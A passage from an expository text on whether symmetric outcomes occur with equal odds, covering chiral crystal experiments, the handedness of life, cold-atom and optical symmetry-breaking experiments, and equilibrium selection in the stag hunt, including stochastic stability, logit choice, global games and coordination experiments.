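The results of runs 3 and 5 look like tosses of a fair coin, and the others plainly don't. Sodium bromate, a closely related salt, gave the same irregular pattern. For some months Viedma thought the weak nuclear force might be the cause, but that force would act equally in every run. He concluded that traces of some handed substance, too small to detect, sometimes got into the dishes. Changing suppliers and purifying the salt didn't remove the effect, and nobody has identified the substance.

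The bias needn't have been large. Each dish held about 550 crystals, so chance alone would typically give one form an excess of about 4%. If 54.5% of the crystals tended to be L, the excess would be 9%, or about twice as much as chance, and L would have the majority in roughly 98% of dishes. Grinding would then turn each majority into a pure sample. A bias the size of the one Wu and colleagues counted would give the same hand in about 94% of dishes. (These figures treat the crystals as independent and equal in size.)

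Cruz, Hernández-Lechuga and Domínguez-Valle also found a bias. They grew crystals in still dishes over a number of years and got significantly more right-handed than left-handed ones in most experiments. Plastic dishes or fungal spores reversed the bias, and they consider biological contamination the most likely cause. The bias towards right-handed crystals matches Viedma's if he kept the labels of his first paper, where L crystals turn light clockwise. Wu and colleagues found the opposite bias, whereas a universal law of physics would favour the same hand in every laboratory.

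### The handedness of life

Nearly all the amino acids in living things are left-handed, and the sugars in DNA and RNA are right-handed. Ordinary chemical reactions make both forms in equal amounts, so either life's handedness arose by chance and later chemistry preserved it, or something favored these forms.

Both accounts need a way to turn a small excess of one form into a complete one. In 1953 the physicist Charles Frank proposed a mechanism in which each form speeds up its own production and suppresses the other. An even mixture is then unstable, like the ball on the hilltop. Sodium chlorate shows that real substances can behave like this, but it is a salt, and its crystals lose their handedness when they dissolve. In an organic reaction studied by Kenso Soai, left- and right-handed sodium chlorate crystals lead to opposite forms of the product, with up to 98% purity.

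The weak force is the best-known candidate for a universal bias toward one handedness. *Broken symmetry between RNA enantiomers in a crystal lattice* cites a calculated excess of about one molecule in 10¹⁵, which nobody has measured. In a sample of n molecules, the chance excess is about 1/√n, so the two excesses are equal when n is about 10³⁰, or roughly 170 tonnes of a typical amino acid.

In the 1980s, Kondepudi and George Nelson showed how such a weak bias might still decide the outcome. In their model, two substances that are neither left- nor right-handed combine into a molecule that can be either. Each form promotes its own production, and opposite forms destroy each other in pairs. Above a critical concentration of the ingredients, an even mixture of the two forms becomes unstable. If the concentration rises slowly past this point, the cumulative effect of the bias grows in proportion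 to the time available, because it always pushes the same way. Chance fluctuations partly cancel, so their effect grows only with the square root of that time.

The ratio r of the accumulated push to the typical accumulated fluctuation is proportional to g√V/γ^(1/4), where g is the strength of the bias, V is the volume of the solution and γ is the rate at which the concentration rises.

| r | Chance that the favoured hand wins |
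|---|---|
| 0.1 | 54% |
| 0.5 | 69% |
| 1 | 84% |
| 2 | 98% |

Raising r from 0.5 to 2 takes 16 times the volume or a rise 256 times slower. A large lake over thousands of years might therefore show the effect of a bias too weak to detect in any laboratory. But the same process would amplify any other steady bias, such as a handed mineral surface or polarised light, and almost all of these would be stronger than one part in 10¹⁵. Viedma's sporadic results suggest that such influences are hard to exclude even in a laboratory. Those results make a local bias, perhaps itself an accident of place, more plausible than a universal one.

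We can't tell from the handedness of life whether it arose by chance or from a bias, because all known life seems to share one origin and so provides only one outcome. Equal odds would have produced that outcome with probability 1/2, and a decisive bias towards it with probability 1, so observing it favours the bias by a factor of two at most. A second, independent origin of life with the same hand would double that factor, whereas one with the opposite hand would rule out a decisive universal bias.

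## Cold atoms in an optical cavity

In *Exploring Symmetry Breaking at the Dicke Quantum Phase Transition*, Baumann, Mottl and colleagues (2011) at ETH Zürich measured whether two equivalent states occur equally often, using cold atoms in an optical cavity that they could reset and run again ten times a second. A stirred dish of sodium chlorate, by contrast, takes hours to give one outcome, and the next dish may contain different traces of dust. When the physicists ran their system slowly, the odds of the two states were far from equal.

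### Two patterns of atoms

The experiment starts with about 200,000 rubidium atoms at roughly a ten-millionth of a degree above absolute zero. At that temperature they form a Bose–Einstein condensate, in which nearly all the atoms share one quantum state and spread smoothly through a small cloud. The cloud sits in an optical cavity, a pair of mirrors 0.176 mm apart between which light bounces many times before it escapes. A laser beam shines on the cloud from the side.

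An imaginary chessboard divides the cloud into squares half a wavelength wide (about 0.4 thousandths of a millimetre). Atoms on both colours scatter laser light into the cavity, but the light waves from the white squares are half a cycle out of step with those from the black. With equal numbers of atoms on each colour, the waves cancel and the cavity stays dark. If the white squares hold a few more atoms, a little light remains. Together with the laser beam, this light pulls atoms towards the white squares, which leaves more light in the cavity.

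At low laser power, the atoms' motion smooths out any such imbalance. Above a threshold power, the imbalance grows and the atoms gather on either the white squares or the black ones. The two patterns are identical except for a shift of half a wavelength.

The same group had first produced this transition in *The Dicke Quantum Phase Transition with a Superfluid Gas* (2009), which proposed studying symmetry breaking through the phase of the escaping light, meaning the timing of its peaks and troughs. In the 2011 experiment, the physicists compared this phase with the laser's. The difference always took one of two values, half a cycle apart, so they could tell which pattern had formed. When they turned the laser down, the pattern dissolved and the smooth cloud returned, and they could cross the threshold again.

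### Ten crossings at a time

Each run consisted of ten crossings within one second. The phase reading drifted by about a twentieth of a cycle per second, and a minute passed between runs. Baumann and colleagues could therefore tell whether two crossings in the same run gave the same pattern, but not whether the usual pattern was the same from one run to the next. So they calculated an imbalance for each run, equal to one tenth of the difference between the white and black counts, instead of counting white and black over the whole experiment.

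The table shows what ten tosses of a fair coin would give. There are 1,024 equally likely sequences of heads and tails.

| Split | Imbalance | Sequences out of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 9 to 1 | 0.8 | 20 |
| 8 to 2 | 0.6 | 90 |
| 7 to 3 | 0.4 | 240 |
| 6 to 4 | 0.2 | 420 |
| 5 to 5 | 0 | 252 |

In 156 runs of slow crossings, 73% gave the same pattern all ten times and 12% had an imbalance below 0.5. With equal odds, the figures would be about 0.2% and 89%.

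A single fixed bias can't explain both numbers. If one pattern had a 96.9% chance at every crossing, 73% of runs would give ten out of ten, but only about 0.3% would have an imbalance below 0.5. That would be fewer than one of the 156 runs, but there were about 19. So the bias must have been strong in most runs and weak in some.

### A few dozen atoms too many

The physicists traced the bias to the cloud's size and position. Because the cloud is finite and denser in the middle, the white and black squares rarely cover exactly the same number of atoms, even before the laser comes on. They calculated a difference of at most about 40 atoms out of 200,000. Moving the cloud by half a wavelength reverses the difference. The cloud's position relative to the mirrors probably changed between runs, and the bias changed with it.

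They could check this because a small imbalance leaves a little light in the cavity below the threshold. They detected this light, although it averaged less than 0.02 photons. In every run that gave the same pattern ten times, the faint light already had the phase that the bright light had later. Runs with more early light were also more lopsided, and the 10% of runs with the least had a much smaller average imbalance.

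If the cloud had drifted by more than half a wavelength during a run, the bias would have kept changing sides, and the two patterns would have come out about equally often. The slow runs rule out such drift, since most of them gave one pattern throughout. Still, an even count can come from a varying bias as well as from no bias. A similar problem arises with Viedma's crystal dishes, which gave lopsided results in some runs and even ones in others.

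### Faster crossings

The physicists then raised the laser power more quickly, using 356 runs in total. The faster the crossing, the smaller the average imbalance, which approached 0.25. They took this as the value for equal odds. It isn't zero because the measure ignores which side is ahead, so chance differences in ten tosses count as imbalance. In the table of coin tosses, multiplying each imbalance by its number of sequences and adding up gives 2 + 16 + 54 + 96 + 84 = 252. Dividing by the 1,024 possible sequences gives an average of about 0.246.

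This test is not sensitive to small biases. Odds of 55 to 45 would give an average of 0.26, and odds of 60 to 40 would give 0.29. With 50 runs at one speed, the standard error of the average would be about 0.03. The fast crossings therefore show that the odds had moved close to even, but a bias of several percentage points could have remained.

### Freezing before the threshold

The speed of the crossing matters because the atoms respond more slowly as they near the threshold. The Kibble–Zurek argument divides the crossing into two stages. Far from the threshold, the atoms have time to adjust to each change in the laser. Close to it, the laser changes faster than they can respond, so their state is effectively frozen. After the threshold, whatever imbalance they had when they froze grows into a full pattern.

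The atoms freeze when the time left before the threshold equals the time they need to respond. In the slow crossings, the coupling between atoms and light rose by 1.8% of its threshold value per millisecond. According to the formula that Baumann and colleagues use for the response time, the atoms froze about 0.4% below the threshold, roughly a quarter of a millisecond before reaching it. In a crossing ten times faster, they would freeze about 2% below it.

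Freezing later helps the bias, because feedback has multiplied it by then. Let s be the coupling as a fraction of its threshold value, and suppose that the white squares start with 40 extra atoms. The light from these atoms adds s² × 40 to the difference, the light from the added atoms adds s⁴ × 40, and so on:

40 × (1 + s² + s⁴ + …) = 40/(1 − s²)

Quantum fluctuations, as well as the bias, affect which pattern forms. Even in a perfectly centred cloud, the difference between the colours is uncertain by half the square root of the number of atoms, or about 224. This uncertainty also grows near the threshold, but only as the fourth root of the same factor if losses of light and atoms are ignored. The atoms settle into the favoured pattern if the total difference, from the bias and the fluctuation together, is in its direction when they freeze.

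| Coupling when the atoms freeze | Bias (atoms) | Fluctuations (atoms) | Chance of the favoured pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 224 | 57% |
| 90% of threshold | 211 | 339 | 73% |
| 95% of threshold | 410 | 400 | 85% |
| 99% of threshold | 2,010 | 595 | 99.96% |

The physicists' own model includes the losses and averages over different cloud positions. They fitted it to the measurements at all speeds by adjusting only the largest possible bias. The fit gave 77 atoms, nearly twice the 40 they had calculated, but they considered this reasonable agreement.

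Equal odds therefore need fluctuations larger than the bias when the atoms freeze, because that is when the choice is made. If the laser power rises slowly, a ratio of 40 to 224 at the start of a run is a poor guide to the odds. For a similar reason, the magnet that cooled suddenly had more even odds than the same magnet in equilibrium.

Rams, Dziarmaga and Zurek (2019), in *Symmetry breaking bias and the dynamics of a quantum phase transition*, calculated how slowly a line of quantum spins must cross a phase transition for a bias to determine which way the spins point. Neighbouring spins start to line up as the sideways field on the line falls past a critical value. A fast crossing leaves stretches of spins pointing opposite ways, with about half the spins in each direction, while in a slow crossing nearly all the spins follow the bias. In units set by the coupling between neighbours, the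 crossing time that separates these two outcomes is about 0.145/g^(16/15), where g is the bias. A bias of 0.01 therefore determines the direction in crossings that take longer than about 20 units, and a bias ten times weaker does so in those longer than about 230. Even a very weak bias matters if the crossing is slow enough, so an experimenter may reasonably worry that outside disturbances "suggested" the outcome, as Rams and colleagues put it.

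Experimenters can also choose the outcome. In a final experiment, the Zürich group let the atoms settle into one pattern, turned off the laser and turned it on again a moment later. During the pause the atoms kept moving, and their density swung between the white and black patterns about 7,500 times a second. The two patterns were still equivalent, but the length of the pause determined whether the atoms returned to the old pattern or switched to the other one.

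### Ten atoms, and a single circuit

The review *Cavity QED with Quantum Gases* (2021) concludes that a bias broke the symmetry in the Zürich experiment, "as probably in all realistic experiments". Later groups have tried to reduce the bias. Ho, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Optomechanical self-organization in a mesoscopic atom array*, produced the same transition with only 10 to 22 atoms, each held in its own focused laser beam. They spaced the beams so that neighbouring atoms have to move in opposite directions to form a pattern. A drift of the whole row to one side therefore helps half the atoms towards one pattern and half towards the other, and so favours neither.

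As the experimenters raised the laser power, the light from repeated trials split into two symmetric branches. When they deliberately moved neighbouring beams in opposite directions, by at most 8 nanometres, the average shifted steadily to one side. Once the laser was past the threshold, this response was stronger with 18 atoms than with 14. The symmetric branches are good evidence that the bias was small when the beams were not deliberately moved. But the readings in them aren't all independent outcomes, because each trial contributed many readings, and a group this small sometimes switched from one pattern to the other within a trial, as very small magnets do.

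*Collective magnetism of atomic momentum states* (2025) used atoms that could be in either of two states of motion. The experimenters measured the share of atoms in each state in each trial, averaged the product of the two shares over the trials, and divided this by the product of the two average shares. The result is 1 if every trial splits its atoms evenly, and 0 if every trial puts all its atoms in one state, sometimes one and sometimes the other. This ratio can distinguish something like equal mixing from the selection of one state per trial, but it doesn't measure the odds, because it would also be 0 if one state were selected in nine trials out of ten. The paper reports only "some evidence" for spontaneous symmetry breaking.

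Ning, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Experimental observation of spontaneous symmetry breaking in a quantum phase transition*, object that a small bias broke the symmetry in the cavity experiments, so it did not break spontaneously. They used a superconducting circuit in which a qubit (a circuit with two energy levels) interacts with a resonator that stores microwaves. They raised the coupling between the two over 3 millionths of a second. Past the threshold, the microwave field has two possible states that mirror each other.

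Like a finite quantum magnet, a perfectly isolated and symmetric circuit would end up in a superposition of both states. The experimenters saw the interference pattern that marks such a superposition fade as the field grew. They attribute the fading to information about the field continuously leaking into the circuit's surroundings. This leaves a classical mixture, in which each run has one state or the other.

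This is evidence about how a single outcome arises, which Galam and Walliser called the implementation problem. It is much weaker evidence about the odds. Ning and colleagues infer from the symmetry of their reconstructed distribution that the two states are equally likely. But they built that distribution from many repeated measurements, up to 20 hours for one set, and did not record which state each run ended in. They also report some imbalance between the two states, which grew as the coupling rose. Their objection to the cavity experiments therefore also applies, to some extent, to the circuit.

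### Counting millions of outcomes

Experiments with light can be repeated many more times. Roques-Carmes, Salamin and colleagues (2023), in *Biasing the quantum vacuum to control macroscopic probability distributions*, used an optical parametric oscillator, a crystal between mirrors that converts laser light into light of half the frequency. The new light can have either of two phases, half a cycle apart. It grows out of vacuum fluctuations, the small random fields that quantum theory predicts even where there are no photons. They restarted the process 10,000 times a second by switching the laser off and on.

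With no bias, the sequence of outcomes passed standard tests of randomness. The experimenters then added extremely weak pulses of light with one of the two phases and measured 20,000 outcomes at each setting. The results fit a formula from their theory:

p = ½ [1 + erf(2b)]

Here b² is the average number of photons in the added pulse, and erf is the error function, which comes from the area under a bell curve. The vacuum fluctuations follow a bell curve, the pulse shifts it, and p is the share of its area on the favoured side.

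| Photons in the added pulse | Chance of the favoured phase |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.001 | 54% |
| 0.01 | 61% |
| 0.25 | 92% |
| 1 | 99.8% |

In the experimenters' simulations, the final light contains about ten billion photons per pulse, so one extra photon at the start can determine the phase of all of them.

The timing of the bias matters too. Choi, Salamin and colleagues (2024), in *Observing the dynamics of quantum states generated inside nonlinear optical cavities*, used the same kind of oscillator but added the weak pulse after the laser had begun to amplify the fluctuations. The longer they waited, the stronger the pulse had to be to shift the odds by the same amount. We should expect this if the odds depend on the size of the bias relative to the fluctuations before the oscillator settles into one state.

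The best evidence for equal odds comes from a loop of optical fibre in Auckland. Light in the loop can have two polarisations, and above a threshold one becomes brighter than the other. Imperfections in the fibre normally favour one. Coen, Garbin and colleagues (2023), in *Nonlinear topological symmetry protection in a dissipative system*, adjusted the loop so that the two polarisations swap places on every trip around it. If an imperfection helps the first polarisation on one trip, it helps the second on the next, and the effects cancel. The first polarisation then ends up brighter on either odd trips or even trips.

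The Auckland group recorded 2.4 million outcomes, cut them into 100 parts and ran a standard set of randomness tests on each. The sequence passed every test. The simplest test, which counts ones and zeros, would detect odds of 51 to 49 in most of the parts but would usually miss 50.2 to 49.8. Quinn, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Random number generation using spontaneous symmetry breaking in a Kerr resonator*, repeated the tests with 32 million outcomes, which also passed. Counting ones and zeros in a sample that large would probably reveal a steady bias of more than about 0.1 percentage points. The equal odds here come from the design, in which the swapping removes a bias that would otherwise be there.

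The group later linked as many as 100 pulses of light in one loop, each acting as a spin. Quinn, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Coherent Ising Machine Based on Polarization Symmetry Breaking*, report that unlinked pulses take either state with equal probability. When they linked 64 pulses in a line and made neighbours favour opposite states, the line reached its lowest energy in only about 1.5% of trials. In the rest, at least one neighbouring pair ended in the same state. The line was more likely to reach its lowest energy when it crossed the threshold more slowly, probably because the pulses had longer to respond to one another before their states were fixed.

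## A stag hunt in a large population

The two patterns of atoms in the optical cavity were mirror images, so nothing about them could favour one, but the equilibria of a stag hunt differ in ways that might be enough to select one. In Ana and Ben's stag hunt, each gets 4 if both go for the stag, a hunter who goes for it alone gets 0, and a hunter who goes for hares gets 3 whatever the other does. Game theorists have two standards for ranking the equilibria of a stag hunt, and in this game they give different rankings.

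### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

An equilibrium is payoff-dominant if it is better for every player than the other equilibria. Stag-stag is payoff-dominant because each hunter gets 4, compared with 3 in hare-hare.

In a symmetric two-by-two game, an equilibrium is risk-dominant if its action is the better reply when the other player is thought equally likely to choose either action. If Ana thinks Ben is equally likely to hunt the stag or hares, she expects 2 from the stag and 3 from hares, so hare-hare is risk-dominant. If both hunters hold this belief, both hunt hares every time, as in van Damme's version of the game.

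This is because a hunter who switches from stag to hare while the other keeps hunting stag loses 1, while one who switches from hare to stag while the other keeps hunting hare loses 3. Hunting stag is therefore the better choice only if the other hunter will do so with probability above 3/4. Under Harsanyi and Selten's general definition, which also covers players with different payoffs, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one with the larger product of the two players' losses. The product is 1 × 1 = 1 at stag-stag and 3 × 3 = 9 at hare-hare, so hare-hare is risk-dominant.

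Harsanyi and Selten's 1988 theory selects stag-stag because it gives priority to payoff dominance and uses risk dominance only where payoff dominance does not settle the choice. The argument for this is that both hunters can see that stag-stag is better for both. But Ana's preference for stag-stag gives her a reason to go for the stag only if she expects Ben to go too, and Ben is in the same position, an objection similar to Gilbert's objection to focal points. In 1995 Harsanyi changed his mind and published a new theory that relies on risk dominance, which selects hare-hare.

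### Counting mistakes

In 1993, H. Peyton Young and, separately, Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob published models in which a population plays the game over and over. The players usually choose whatever would have done well against recent play, rather than reasoning about each other, and they occasionally make mistakes.

Suppose ten hunters go out every day. Each knows how many of the ten hunted stag yesterday and picks the best action against a partner drawn from that group. If eight or more hunted stag, stag is the better choice, with an expected payoff of at least 4 × 0.8 = 3.2. If seven or fewer did, that payoff is at most 4 × 0.7 = 2.8, and hare is better. Each day, each hunter has a 5% chance of doing the opposite by mistake.

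If the group is hunting stags, three mistakes on the same day are enough to switch everyone to hares, which happens on average once in 87 days. If the group is hunting hares, switching everyone to stags takes eight mistakes on the same day, which happens about once in 620 million days. In the long run, the group therefore hunts hares about 7 million times as often as stags, whichever it started with. If the chance of a mistake falls to 1%, the ratio rises to about 26 billion.

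An equilibrium is stochastically stable if the population still spends a positive share of its time there as the chance of a mistake shrinks to zero. Dean Foster and Young introduced the term in 1990. In this example, only hare-hare is stochastically stable. The risk-dominant equilibrium is also the stochastically stable one in other simple two-by-two games where players meet at random, because it takes fewer mistakes to move the population out of the other equilibrium.

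### How long the long run is

The most obvious difficulty is how long the hunters take to leave an equilibrium. The table gives the average time for each equilibrium if they hunt once a day and make mistakes 5% of the time.

| Hunters | Mistakes needed to leave stags | Average wait | Mistakes needed to leave hares | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 87 days | 8 | 1.7 million years |
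| 30 | 8 | 32 years | 23 | Over 10²¹ years |
| 50 | 13 | 3,600 years | 38 | Over 10³⁶ years |

A village of fifty that started out hunting stags would probably still be hunting them centuries later, even though the theory predicts hares. Sweden had to pass a law to move its traffic to the right, rather than wait for enough drivers to stray there by accident.

Crawford adds that people who keep playing the same game usually learn to predict each other, so they make fewer mistakes. If the mistakes fade quickly enough, the group stays in one equilibrium permanently, as in his model of the effort experiments. A constant rate of mistakes makes more sense where new people keep joining or players keep being surprised. He also notes that no real data can refute a prediction about the long run.

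The wait can be much shorter if people deal only with their neighbours. Suppose the hunters stand in a circle, and each hunts separately with the neighbour on either side but must make the same choice for both. A hunter with one neighbour hunting stags and the other hunting hares gets 4 from hunting stags and 6 from hunting hares. One mistaken switch to hares can therefore spread all the way round if the neighbours reconsider before the hunter who made it does. Adding hunters makes the first such mistake come sooner. To get back to stags, at least half the hunters would have to make mistakes, because hunting stags is the better choice only for a hunter whose neighbours are both doing so.

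### Noisy choice and the Gibbs distribution

The chance of a mistake may also depend on how much it lowers the player's payoff. Under logit choice, a player picks each action with probability proportional to exp(payoff/T), where T measures the noise. At T = 1, a hunter whose partner goes for the stag does the same 73% of the time, because hunting hares instead would lower the payoff by only 1. If the partner hunts hares, the hunter goes for the stag only 5% of the time, because that mistake lowers the payoff by 3.

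Lawrence Blume connected this rule to physics in 1993. If players revise their choices one at a time by logit choice, and the game has a potential, then the long-run probabilities follow the Gibbs distribution, with the potential in place of minus the energy. Miękisz (2018) states the result for larger groups in *Stochastic stability in spatial games*. He also gives a convenient potential for any symmetric two-by-two game: a − c when both players choose the first action, d − b when both choose the second, and 0 when they differ. In the stag hunt these are 1, 3 and 0, the same numbers as the losses from leaving each equilibrium. The weights at T = 1 are then:

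- Both go for the stag: e¹ = 2.72
- Both hunt hares: e³ = 20.09
- Ana goes for the stag and Ben for hares: e⁰ = 1
- Ana goes for hares and Ben for the stag: e⁰ = 1

The weights add up to 24.80, so both hunters choose hare about 81% of the time, both choose stag about 11% of the time, and they choose differently the remaining 8%.

We can check this by comparing how likely the pair is to move in each direction between two states. Suppose it is Ana's turn. The chance that both are hunting stag and she switches to hares is 0.110 × 0.27, or about 0.029. The chance that Ben is hunting stag alone and she joins him is 0.040 × 0.73, also about 0.029. The same balance holds between every other pair of neighbouring states, so the probabilities stay constant.

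| Noise T | Both stag | Both hare | They differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25% | 30% | 45% |
| 2 | 20% | 55% | 25% |
| 1 | 11% | 81% | 8% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 98% | 0.5% |

As with the two-spin magnet, a lot of noise makes the mixing nearly equal. With very little noise, the hunters are almost always at the risk-dominant equilibrium.

The odds between the two equilibria depend only on how much a player loses by leaving each one. The part of the payoff that depends only on the partner's choice (k in the two-spin magnet) doesn't affect the odds, however large it is.

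A larger group favors hare more strongly. If n hunters each earn the average of their payoffs against all the others, the potentials of the two equilibria differ by n. At T = 1, everyone hunting hare is therefore eⁿ times as likely as everyone hunting stag, or about 22,000 times for ten hunters. In *The Exact Solution of Spatial Logit Response Games*, Konno and Ioannides solve the case of a very large circle and show that the share of players choosing the payoff-dominant action falls to zero as the noise does. Their formula, like Sarkar and Benjamin's, counts the field once per player, although each player plays two games. Counting it twice reduces the share of stag hunters at T = 1 from 1.6% to 0.3% but does not change their conclusion.

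### Equal odds as a special case

At the two gates, a player who deviates from either equilibrium loses 1, so north and south have equal weights, as up and down do in the corresponding two-spin magnet. Logit choice therefore produces equal odds without a separate rule when the loss from deviating is the same at both equilibria.

Zimmaro, Galam and Javarone (2024), in *Asymmetric games on networks*, apply this to a population in which half prefer one option and half the other. With enough rationality (little noise), most people end up on the same option, and the paper describes the two outcomes as equally probable. The equal odds follow from the symmetry of the equations if the starting point is also symmetric, and are not based on a count of outcomes.

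Equal potentials do not always give equal odds in a large group. Miękisz (2018), in *Stochastic stability in spatial three-player games*, studies players on a triangular grid who play in threes. He chooses payoffs for which everyone playing A and everyone playing B have the same potential. For any fixed number of players, each occurs half the time as the noise shrinks to zero. But a lone player who deviates from A loses less than one who deviates from B. If the noise is low but fixed and the grid is large enough, some players are always deviating, and almost everybody else plays A because deviations from A lose less. At the gates, by contrast, the odds are equal for every group size because the gates are interchangeable in every respect.

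The outcome therefore depends on whether noise falls before or after the population grows, as it did for the magnet. Miękisz cites an argument by Eric van Damme and Jörgen Weibull that making mistakes extremely rare would take players too much effort. If so, low but fixed noise is more realistic for a large population.

### Changing the kind of mistake

The counting argument assumed that people err equally often in both equilibria. Crawford reports that James Bergin and Barton Lipman showed in 1996 that if the rate of mistakes can differ between states, a suitable choice of rates can select any equilibrium. In the group of ten, it takes three mistakes to leave the stag equilibrium and eight to leave the hare equilibrium. Suppose the chance of a mistake is ε among hare hunters but ε³ among stag hunters, perhaps because a stag hunt demands more concentration. Leaving the stag equilibrium then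 has a probability of order ε⁹ and leaving the hare equilibrium ε⁸, so in the long run the group mostly hunts stags.

The theory still has content, but its prediction now depends on why people make mistakes. If people make a mistake less often when it would lose them more, as under logit choice, they make fewer mistakes at hare-hare than at stag-stag, and the case for hares becomes stronger.

How players learn also matters. *Equilibrium transitions in finite populations of players* (Miękisz, 2018) reviews a model by Arthur Robson and Fernando Vega-Redondo in which players meet in random pairs and copy whichever action earned more on average that day. Suppose 20 hunters are all hunting hares and two go for the stag by mistake. If they happen to meet each other, each gets 4, stag hunters have the higher average, and the others begin to copy them. Two mistakes are therefore enough to move the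 population to stags, but moving it back takes five. If five hare hunters all meet stag hunters, ten stag hunters get 4 and five get 0, an average of 2.67 against 3 for hares. Four hare hunters can at most lower the stag hunters' average to 3, which only ties with hares. Because it takes fewer mistakes to reach stag hunting than to leave it, this population hunts stags in the long run.

As the population grows, the favoured equilibrium can change from hares to stags and back to hares. With four hunters, a single hare hunter leaves the other three with an average payoff of 8/3, so one mistake is enough to leave stags, while two are needed to leave hares. By Miękisz's formula, hares have this advantage only when there are fewer than five players. In very large populations, hares are favoured again if the rate of mistakes stays fixed, because a lucky meeting between two stag hunters hardly affects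 the average.

Even when the payoffs and the number of players are fixed, which option wins can depend on how players make mistakes. In *Stochastic stability in spatial games*, Miękisz gives a game with three options for players on a circle. If all mistakes are equally likely, the same option wins at any group size, but under logit choice a different one wins in small groups. For one choice of payoffs, the winner changes at 12 players.

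### A little private uncertainty

Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme showed in 1993 that a small amount of uncertainty about the payoffs can leave a single equilibrium. They called such games global games. Suppose hunting hares gives a payoff x that changes from day to day, while hunting stag still gives 4 to each hunter in a pair and 0 to a lone hunter. If both hunters knew x exactly, there would be two equilibria whenever x was between 0 and 4. Now suppose x can also fall outside that range, all its values are about equally likely, and each hunter sees it with their own small error.

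1. A hunter whose reading is well above 4 hunts hares, because even a successful stag hunt would pay less.
2. Let c be a number such that everyone with a reading above c hunts hares. A hunter who reads exactly c thinks the other's reading is equally likely to be above or below c. The other therefore hunts hares with a probability of at least 1/2, and the stag is worth at most 2.
3. If c is more than 2, hares are better for this hunter, and also for one with a slightly lower reading. So c can be lowered, again and again, until it reaches 2.
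4. A hunter whose reading is well below 0 goes for the stag. The same argument in reverse raises that limit step by step, also to 2.

In the only equilibrium left, each hunter hunts hares if their reading is above 2 and the stag if it is below. On a day when hares are worth 3, both hunt hares. The cutoff is the same as for risk dominance, because the stag is worth 2 to a hunter with a uniform belief about the other's action. Here the errors in the readings produce that belief, so it doesn't have to be assumed, and only a hunter right at the cutoff holds it. A hunter who reads 3 is practically certain that the other will hunt hares.

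With more than two players, the cutoff is the point where a player is indifferent between the two actions if they think the share of others taking the risky action is equally likely to be any size. This can differ from the cutoff given by Harsanyi and Selten's risk dominance. In 1998, Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin used the method to analyse attacks on a currency, in which selling is profitable only if enough other traders sell. They later found that having a single equilibrium depends on the traders' private information being precise enough relative to public information.

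The main objection is that the argument needs a long chain of reasoning about what others will do, which Crawford considers far beyond what people in experiments usually manage. People might still behave as the theory predicts for simpler reasons, so the theory is worth testing.

### Groups choosing an effort level

Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, ran one of the effort experiments that Crawford analysed, a stag hunt with seven levels. Each person in a group of 14 to 16 earned, in dollars,

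0.60 + 0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) − 0.10 × (own effort)

Each person earned $1.30 if everybody chose 7 and $0.70 if everybody chose 1. Someone who chose 7 when another person chose 1 earned $0.10. Choosing 7 therefore earned more on average than choosing 1 only if the chance that everybody else chose 7 was above one half. In a group of 15 whose members independently choose either 1 or 7, each of the other 14 would have to choose 7 with a probability above 95%.

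*An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results* (Crawford, 1991) reports that efforts varied widely at first and then fell quickly, with 72% of people at the lowest level by the tenth round. The experimenters then made effort free, which removed the risk, and 84% of people immediately chose 7, rising to 96% by the fifth round. When the cost returned, 84% were at the lowest level within five rounds, even though they had just seen nearly everyone choose 7.

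Smaller groups did better. Pairs could reach the best equilibrium, but when the experimenters re-paired people every round, their efforts showed little or no trend.

In his 1997 paper, Crawford compared the predictions of Harsanyi and Selten's theory with people's first choices. With payoff dominance first, the theory correctly predicted the choices of 31% of people in the large groups and 37% in the pairs. Without that priority, it was right for only 2% and 17%. Choosing at random among the seven levels would be right 14% of the time. For later rounds in the large groups, the theory did better without that priority, because risk dominance selects the lowest effort, which most people ended up choosing.

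Counting mistakes also predicts the lowest effort when payoffs depend on the group's minimum. However, it predicts this for any number of players, and it allows every effort level when payoffs depend on the median. In experiments, groups of nine paid by the median always settled at the median of their first round. In one version, all six groups settled on an inferior equilibrium. When 18 people had to bid for the nine places, all eight groups reached the best equilibrium within three to five rounds. They had bid the price so high that only the payoff from the best equilibrium would cover it, so each could infer from the price what the others intended to do.

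Where a group starts can matter as much as its payoffs. Van Huyck, Cook and Battalio (1997), in *Adaptive behavior and coordination failure*, designed a game with a dividing line between two sets of starting points. If people choose the best reply to the average of past play, as a simple theory of learning assumes, groups on different sides of the line should end up at different equilibria, one better for everyone than the other. As predicted, small differences at the start decided which equilibrium a group reached, and the paper traces coordination failures to such small historical accidents.

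For the ten hunters, the dividing line falls between seven and eight stag hunters. Its position can depend on how people learn as well as on the payoffs. *Basins of Attraction* constructs games with three options in which two standard learning rules almost never lead from the same starting point to the same equilibrium.

### Testing global games

Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2004), in *The Theory of Global Games on Test*, imitated a currency attack with groups of 15 people. An earlier version of the paper, *Speculative Attacks and Financial Architecture* (2001), describes 25 sessions with 345 participants. In each situation, people chose between a safe payoff of 20 or 50 and a risky option that paid Y only if enough of them chose it. Y ranged from 10 to 90, and fewer people were needed when it was higher. In most sessions, ten people were needed when Y was 40 and five when it was 60.

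In 13 sessions everybody saw Y. In the other 12, each person saw a private number within 10 of Y. Nearly everyone soon followed a threshold rule, choosing the risky option only when the number they saw was high enough. The table gives the predicted thresholds and the average value of Y above which the risky option succeeded in the larger set of sessions.

| | Safe payoff 20 | Safe payoff 50 |
|---|---|---|
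| Payoff dominance | 20 | 50 |
| Risk dominance | 44 | 67.4 |
| Global game with private numbers | 41.8 | 66.0 |
| Observed, everybody sees Y | 40.5 | 52.8 |
| Observed, private numbers | 44.2 | 54.7 |

Groups came close to risk dominance and the global-game prediction when the safe payoff was 20, and close to payoff dominance when it was 50. Heinemann and colleagues suggest this happened because success required fewer people at the higher values of Y. Across all sessions with public information, statistical tests rejected each theory's exact predictions. But thresholds rose with the safe payoff and with the number of people needed, as risk dominance and global games both predict, while payoff dominance predicts no effect from the number needed.

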